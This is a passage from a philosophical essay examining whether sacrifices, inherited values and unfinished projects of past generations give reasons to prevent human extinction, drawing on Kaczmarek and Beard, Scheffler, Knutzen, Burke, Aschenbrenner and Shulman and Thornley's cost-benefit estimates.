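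They also say these reasons come from the sacrifice, not from the giver's "wishes, dreams and hopes". This makes their view easier to defend against Paine, because on it the dead cannot command the living just by having wanted something. If the neighbours found a better way to help their children than college, they could use the cleaner's money for that.

### How worthwhile is worthwhile enough?

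Finneron-Burns also argues that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. Jeff might need to stay sober for ten years, to match the ten that Michael lost, or he might need to live as long as he can. She considers several ways to distinguish a worthwhile sacrifice from a wasted one, and thinks the ambiguity makes the argument less persuasive.

Kaczmarek and Beard reply that they don't need to draw a line. A sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and making it more worthwhile is always better. Whether we are obliged to do so depends at least on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits the burdens we are inclined to bear anyway. Their original article had already limited how much we must give up. Nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than their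 own. And if obligations to the past are to decide what we do, they should broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life.

The exchange also led Kaczmarek and Beard to think that their principle covers too few cases. Suppose Michael had given up ten years of life to give Jeff only five. The transplant would not have made a greater good possible, but Jeff would still seem to wrong Michael by drinking those years away. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest changing "a greater good" to "some good", though they warn that this may cause other complications.

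### Benefits for people who do not exist yet

Michael's sacrifice was meant to benefit Jeff. Finneron-Burns argues that if extinction is a similar case, humanity's survival must also benefit someone. One candidate she considers is humanity itself, which would benefit by lasting longer. But then one person living for two billion years would be better for humanity than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years, which is hard to believe.

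Kaczmarek and Beard argue that benefiting humanity need not mean making it last longer. They borrow an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. The species survives, but without history, traditions or any relationship between parents and children, so it loses much of what makes humanity valuable.

Kaczmarek and Beard prefer to say that the benefit goes to the future people themselves. Finneron-Burns objects that they assume, without support, that bringing someone into existence can benefit them. They do assume this, but they don't claim that it gives us a duty to create anyone. They claim only that good future lives make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and that we should care about this for the sake of the people who made them. Many ordinary duties work this way. If you promise a neighbour in hospital that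 you will water her tomatoes and then let them die, you wrong her, not the tomatoes.

Kaczmarek and Beard also defend the assumption itself. Most of us think that creating a miserable person harms that person, so it seems arbitrary to deny that creating a happy person benefits them. They add that we are grateful to people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, even though many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so he did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. The second argument is weaker, because someone born in 1990 might admire Petrov or be grateful on their parents' behalf. But even a reader who rejects both arguments can think that a future full of good lives is worth wanting, and that someone who gave up a great deal to make it possible had a sensible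 aim.

James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, finds Finneron-Burns's critique convincing and raises a further problem. He groups the sacrifice account with other views that give humanity's survival some value beyond the welfare of future people. He imagines a future in which every life is barely not worth living, then improves the lives one at a time until all are barely worth living. If the extra value always counts, it can make survival better than extinction even when there are slightly more bad lives than good ones. If it counts only after a certain point in the series, Fanciullo thinks the choice of point will be arbitrary.

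This is less of a problem for the sacrifice account than for some of the other views. Michael gave Jeff the liver so that he could have a good life. If the liver had brought Jeff only agony, he would not have wronged Michael by refusing further treatment. Similarly, people who made sacrifices so that their descendants could live well have little reason to complain if we prevent a future that would be bad overall. In a later article, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo sees advantages in views that treat humanity's value as conditional, though he thinks they also face a challenge.

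### Whose sacrifices count, and for how long?

The account covers fewer past people than it might seem to. Most people who gave up a lot did it for people they knew, as parents do for their children. Many soldiers were conscripts. Enslaved people made no sacrifice in the required sense, because others took their labour by force. This leads to an uncomfortable result for a theory about what we owe the past. If we let a harbour fall into ruin, a volunteer who helped to build it might have a complaint, but a slave who worked beside him would not.

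People who acted for the sake of humanity's whole future are rarer. Kaczmarek and Beard mention Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. They also mention Bertrand Russell and other campaigners, who tried to get arrested to draw attention to the danger of nuclear weapons. Russell spent a week in prison at eighty-nine, which was admirable but a much smaller sacrifice than ten years of life.

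Many sacrifices have also already achieved their purpose. If Jeff had stayed sober, lived happily for forty years and never had children, Michael would surely have been delighted. Similarly, suppose a health worker caught a fatal fever while vaccinating people against smallpox, a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. If humanity came to a peaceful end in 2500, it would be strange to say that she had died for too little.

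Kaczmarek and Beard could say that her sacrifice would still become more worthwhile if humanity continued. But this reply doesn't explain how the strength of her complaint changes as the benefits add up. If its strength depends on all the good that extinction would prevent, then it comes mostly from the number of future lives, and people who think those lives give us no reason to create them will be suspicious. If the complaint gets weaker as the benefits grow, which seems more natural, then she has a strong objection only to an early extinction.

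### A freely chosen end

The limits on how much we can be obliged to give up matter most in Parfit's own case. To keep humanity going, some people would have to refuse the life-extending treatment and give up more than 900 years of life each. A soldier who died at twenty lost perhaps sixty years. If making a sacrifice can't oblige others to make a greater one, no soldier's sacrifice can oblige anyone to refuse the treatment.

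Some philosophers who deny that we can wrong people by not creating them follow T. M. Scanlon, who tests moral principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, only the reasons of individuals count on this test, so millions of dead soldiers could not pool their complaints into a stronger claim against one living person. The last generation would also not have wasted what it inherited. If eight billion people each lived for a thousand years, they would enjoy as much life as 100 billion people who lived to eighty.

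Voluntary extinction would be easier to criticise if everyone decided not to have children and nobody got a longer life in return. Even then, preventing it would require some women to go through unwanted pregnancies and some people to raise children they would rather not have, which would hardly fit their own idea of a good life. Many of the people who died for posterity also died for its freedom, which makes it harder for them to object to what free people choose. The sacrifice account still gives us a reason not to choose extinction, but its limits make it hard to justify calling the choice a "heinous act", as *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* does.

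Earlier people's sacrifices could be a decisive reason to continue humanity if doing so demanded very little. Suppose that some couples in the last generation would be about equally happy with or without children. What earlier people gave up for the future might then be a good enough reason to have them. Those sacrifices also count against a government that could easily prevent a deadly pandemic but doesn't, although the people the pandemic would kill have a much stronger complaint than past generations do.

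## Unfinished projects, inherited values and what they recommend

In both Ord's argument and the sacrifice account, we owe something because of what past people did for us. Two other arguments also base a reason on the past but don't depend on a debt, so Paine could accept them and still believe that a dead person wants nothing. One is based on our attachment to things that earlier generations made, and the other on projects they began that are still unfinished.

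### Wanting valuable things to last

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our attachment to things we already value, rather than from a duty to promote the good. He thinks valuing something is more than believing it to be valuable. You can accept that the Icelandic sagas are great literature without caring about them. Someone who does value them would be upset if the manuscripts burned, and sees reasons to help preserve them. She wants the sagas to last, which requires readers, so she also has a reason to want people to exist in the future.

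The past matters here because it produced the sagas. Scheffler holds that we cannot be attached to things that have never existed in the way we are to things that have, just as nobody can value a friendship they have not yet formed the way they value an old one. So our concern for the future depends on what exists now or existed before, but it doesn't require us to owe the saga writers anything.

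The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a related bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something better. Suppose a town has a library worth 5 units of value. Someone who cares only about the total would be equally happy to add a park worth 5 or to replace the library with a concert hall worth 10. Cohen thinks we should regret losing the library, because we can value it as the particular thing it is. We can also value something for its connection to us, as a man might prefer his grandmother's chipped teapot to a better one.

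In the last of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*, Scheffler compares his own conservatism with Cohen's and says he does not think it involves an irrational bias. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, likewise argues that favouring existing things of value can be fully rational. Scheffler adds that stronger reasons can outweigh the reasons for favouring existing things, and that people can usually create new things without neglecting the old.

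Cohen's bias adds little to the case against extinction, because extinction would destroy everything we value and replace it with nothing. The bias matters more if something might replace us. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that if we want to save humanity because it is an existing thing of value, we will naturally define it by physical and mental similarity to people alive now. If our descendants became radically alien, their existence might then not count as humanity's survival. Ord would accept such beings as our heirs if they could achieve a good enough future, whereas a conservative could regret the change even if their lives were better than ours.

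In a review of Scheffler's book, Hilary Greaves objects that much of his account describes what we care about without showing that we ought to care about it. This matters in Parfit's example, where everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and have no children. Scheffler can reply that people who did not mind at all whether music survived them would not really value music. But the people in Parfit's example might love music for a thousand years and be content for it to end with them. Arguments that rely on debts have an advantage here, if the debts exist, because a debt remains even when the debtor stops caring about it.

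### Leaving things unfinished

In *On maximizing happiness*, Jonathan Bennett (1978) held that only the welfare of people who actually exist, now or in the future, counts morally. So the happiness that a possible person would enjoy gives us no reason to create that person. Yet Bennett wanted humanity to survive. He saw its past as an exciting story that included long endeavours still under way, and he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". He hinted at a duty to finish important business, but conceded that his attitude was a personal preference.

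Knutzen tries to turn this preference into a reason that other people could share. His argument depends on a difference between art and science. Painters can go on making good pictures forever, but it makes no sense to ask how close they are to completing art. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it, even if human minds can never get all the way. Knutzen calls the value of keeping an activity going perpetuation-value, and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal progress-value. Extinction would end both, but his unfinished-projects account is about progress-value.

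The goal must be worth reaching for its own sake. Knutzen gives the example of a climber, who has no reason to reach the top merely because she has started. If our ancestors had left us a half-finished plan to cover the Sahara with bottle tops, we could drop it without regret.

This makes it harder to see what the past contributes. If understanding nature is worth the effort, a species that had never begun science would have a good reason to start. But Knutzen says the account concerns projects that are already "up and running", and that it would give us no reason to avoid extinction if humans had never taken on any. So having begun a project must matter somehow, though it is not enough by itself.

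Knutzen imagines a relay race lasting many lifetimes. When the last runner wins, the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. In the same way, the Babylonians who recorded eclipses on clay tablets contributed to an astronomy they could not have imagined. If we carry on their work, it becomes part of a larger achievement, which would not happen if another species started again from nothing. This explanation is close to the sacrifice account, because what we do now makes earlier people's efforts more worthwhile. The difference is that abandoning astronomy would be a pity but would not wrong any Babylonian. Knutzen doubts that gratitude or duties to past people help to explain why extinction is bad, and warns against overemphasizing anyone's personal share in the achievement.

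Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for future people to find a unified theory of all physical forces, or to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if scientific progress made them no better off. He considers the objection that a pattern of discoveries over thousands of years might be pointless, just as it would be pointless for millions of people to hold up lights in a beautiful pattern visible only from space if nobody was there to see it. He replies that science is different because people take part in it for the sake of something they value and can understand what it achieves. That seems right about science as we know it, but it leaves open how much the achievement is worth apart from what it does for those people.

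Owen Clifton raises another objection in a paper on the value of rational activity. In the abstract, published by Queen's University, he considers the view that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues, and objects that we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people". One could similarly say that we should help people do science but need not create people to do it. Knutzen could answer that if finishing a project is worthwhile, and only people who do not exist yet can finish it, we have some reason to want them to exist, apart from any benefit to them. Someone who thinks that all value must be value for somebody will not accept this.

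### A society that discovers nothing more

We can compare preservation and completion by imagining a society a million years from now that is completely safe. Its people are happy, its orchestras play, its libraries hold every book ever written, and its schools teach all known physics. But nobody discovers anything new. Knutzen describes a similar society, in which physical limits have ended cultural progress but people still enjoy friendship and art.

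Most of us would think it terrible if a society that had stopped making scientific discoveries died out. Scheffler can easily explain why, since everything its members cared about would be lost. On the unfinished-projects account, the answer depends on why the discoveries stopped. If scientists have learned everything they can, their project is over and gives nobody a reason to continue. Knutzen accepts this result, because he thinks extinction can be bad for several reasons and his account only needs to explain one of them. Suppose instead that a government banned research centuries ago. If a later government might lift the ban, extinction would destroy the last chance of finishing the work. But if the ban is permanent, extinction makes no difference to science, because nobody would have finished the work anyway.

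The two views also differ about whether a lack of progress is bad in itself. Knutzen thinks Scheffler's view gives us no direct reason to object to "indefinite cultural stasis". This is slightly unfair, because Scheffler regards humans as an essentially creative species, and a physicist who values physics wants people to keep asking questions as well as preserve the textbooks. However, this objection to stasis depends on what people happen to value. If everyone had grown up happily reciting old results, nobody would miss research, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with that on Scheffler's view.

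Ord's argument from inheritance also does not easily explain why permanent stagnation might be an existential catastrophe. The unfinished-projects account explains this better, but it still explains only part of the loss, because humanity's potential, as Ord understands it, includes much better lives as well as further discoveries.

### Making amends for past wrongs

Ord also suggests that the wrongs in humanity's past give us a reason to protect its future. Knutzen thinks instead that past injustice gives us reasons to remember it and make amends, but that these tell us how to live if humanity continues, not that it should continue. Similarly, we should make sure that nobody goes hungry, and this may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but nobody would keep humanity going just to feed people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, however, might be a reason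 to keep humanity going.

This objection is mostly right. A factory that has poisoned a village must compensate the villagers and must not close down to avoid paying. Once it has paid, the debt gives it no reason to stay in business. Likewise, a generation that still owed reparations would have a reason not to end humanity yet, but the people in Parfit's example would have a thousand years to pay them. Ord could say that we must also go on remembering the victims for as long as we can, and that only living people can do this. He would then have to explain why we owe dead victims endless remembrance, which brings back the dispute about whether the dead have claims on us.

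### What would a Burkean do?

Someone who wants to protect what past generations left us still has to decide how. In *Burkean Longtermism*, Aschenbrenner says that taking Burke seriously should change longtermists' priorities. He begins with what we pass on to our children and their children, rather than the value of all possible future people. He describes his great-grandmother, who was born in Germany in 1934, saw the firebombing of Dresden and waited a decade for her father to return from captivity in Siberia. Her stories give him a sense of how long history is and how fragile civilisation can be.

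He also puts great trust in inherited habits and institutions, writing that "Tradition is smarter than you." This is a claim about knowledge, whereas Dees's view is that we should respect traditions because our predecessors had an interest in seeing them continue. You might follow an old farmer's advice about when to plant potatoes because he has more experience, even if you owe him nothing.

Aschenbrenner therefore distrusts ambitious plans to steer the distant future. A longtermist in the Middle Ages, he suggests, might have decided it was best to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. Our own plans may look just as bad to later generations. He would rather protect ways of finding and correcting mistakes, such as competition, experiment and religious liberty. He also wants to promote things that have done good over long periods, especially economic growth, and to guard against old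 dangers such as war, plague and tyranny. This includes reducing the risks from pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, though he thinks these might be "less totalizing" concerns than they are for committed longtermists, and he is more hopeful that progress will overcome these risks.

The medieval example is a good reason for humility, but what has worked in the past is a seriously limited guide to preventing extinction. People can learn from a bad harvest or a lost war because some of them survive it, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. We can therefore infer little about how well our institutions would prevent it from the fact that it has never happened. Growth is also odd to defend as a tradition. Aschenbrenner himself says that zero growth has arguably been the historical norm, and the same progress that made us rich gave us nuclear weapons.

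Aschenbrenner also worries about falling birth rates, and writes that "Our sterility threatens the intergenerational compact itself." The partnership does need new generations, but low birth rates would endanger it slowly. If women had 1.5 children each on average, and about 2.1 were needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be around 70% as large as the last. At that rate, eight billion people would take roughly 800 years to shrink to a million. That leaves plenty of time for the kind of correction he recommends, whereas an engineered pandemic might leave none.

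Ord's proposals are more deliberate and more international. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that he recommends taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and reviving the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. He also wants to raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention to $80 million a year and give its staff power to investigate suspected breaches.

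Both writers can find support in Burke. Aschenbrenner quotes his warning that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to use "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Burke also thought that old institutions gradually acquire remedies for their faults, "and the ship proceeds in her course". He treated a growing population as a sign of good government, though he was not recommending a policy of raising the birth rate.

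Ord's best case starts with a fear he shares with Burke, that of breaking something we cannot replace. Burke says the loss of ancient opinions and rules of life "cannot possibly be estimated". He praises the idea of inheritance because "it leaves acquisition free, but it secures what it acquires", and he accuses the French reformers of not caring about "the duration of a building run up in haste". Someone who agreed with him might well see those who rush to build dangerous technologies as today's reckless innovators, and those who want safeguards as the conservatives.

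Burke would probably have distrusted a new world authority, but most of these proposals would strengthen treaties and agencies that already exist. He accepted that a state "without the means of some change" could not preserve itself. So his text gives more support to Ord's efforts to prevent irreversible disasters than to any detailed plan for achieving humanity's potential. Aschenbrenner's caution is a good reason to avoid such plans, but not to worry less about extinction.

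### What is the reason worth?

We can have a reason to prevent extinction without knowing how much to spend on it. A finance minister has to choose an amount, even if a philosopher can leave the question open. Cohen refused to say how far his conservatism should influence what we do when it conflicts with other values. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes this refusal and partly disagrees with it.

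Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that if governments followed the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to how many people could live in the future, they would spend far too much on reducing existential risk. The argument could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for a tiny reduction in that risk, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley therefore recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

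They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They cautiously assume that the measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the measures would be worth $646 billion after discounting for the delay in benefits. This result does not depend on any appeal to ancestors or future generations.

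Ord replied in an online discussion of the chapter that many longtermist views do not demand extreme sacrifices. He would count someone as a longtermist if Burke's partnership gave them an extra reason not to let their generation break the chain, and he saw no good argument that such views must ask too much. Even people who think that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, can accept limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up. Ord wanted the world to spend at least a hundred times as much on existential risks as it did then, which would be only about 0.1 percent of its income, with 1 percent as a possible later goal.

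The authors answered that they had meant only the argument from the huge number of future lives, and agreed that other longtermist arguments do not have this problem. But they said that a government cannot use these other arguments to work out how much an intervention must reduce risk for each billion dollars it costs. This is a fair criticism of the argument from the past. A minister who sincerely believes that we must not betray 10,000 generations still cannot tell from this whether to spend a billion dollars on a measure that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million.

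Cost-benefit analysis doesn't make other reasons unnecessary, though, especially outside the United States. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people and that its government values saving a life about a fifth as much, so the benefits to Britain would be roughly a twenty-fifth as large. With less cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley find that the benefits to Americans would be 20 times the cost. Even then, if Britain paid for the whole set alone, the cost would exceed its benefits. Thornley replied that countries could share the costs, but Ord noted that international agreements are hard to reach.

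Shulman and Thornley also suggest that governments could count what citizens would willingly pay to uphold their moral commitments, as American officials did when they included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, enough to build extensive refuges for survivors of a catastrophe. The money could come from people who care about future lives, people who care about their ancestors, or both.

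This gives the minister a number, but it may not be very stable. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, the figure rose to 50%. The method also measures how much living people care, which may differ from how much they should. Burke would have objected to letting the "temporary possessors" of an inheritance decide what it was worth. If Americans were willing to pay nothing, the method would put the price of their duty to past generations at zero, but that would not show they had no such duty.
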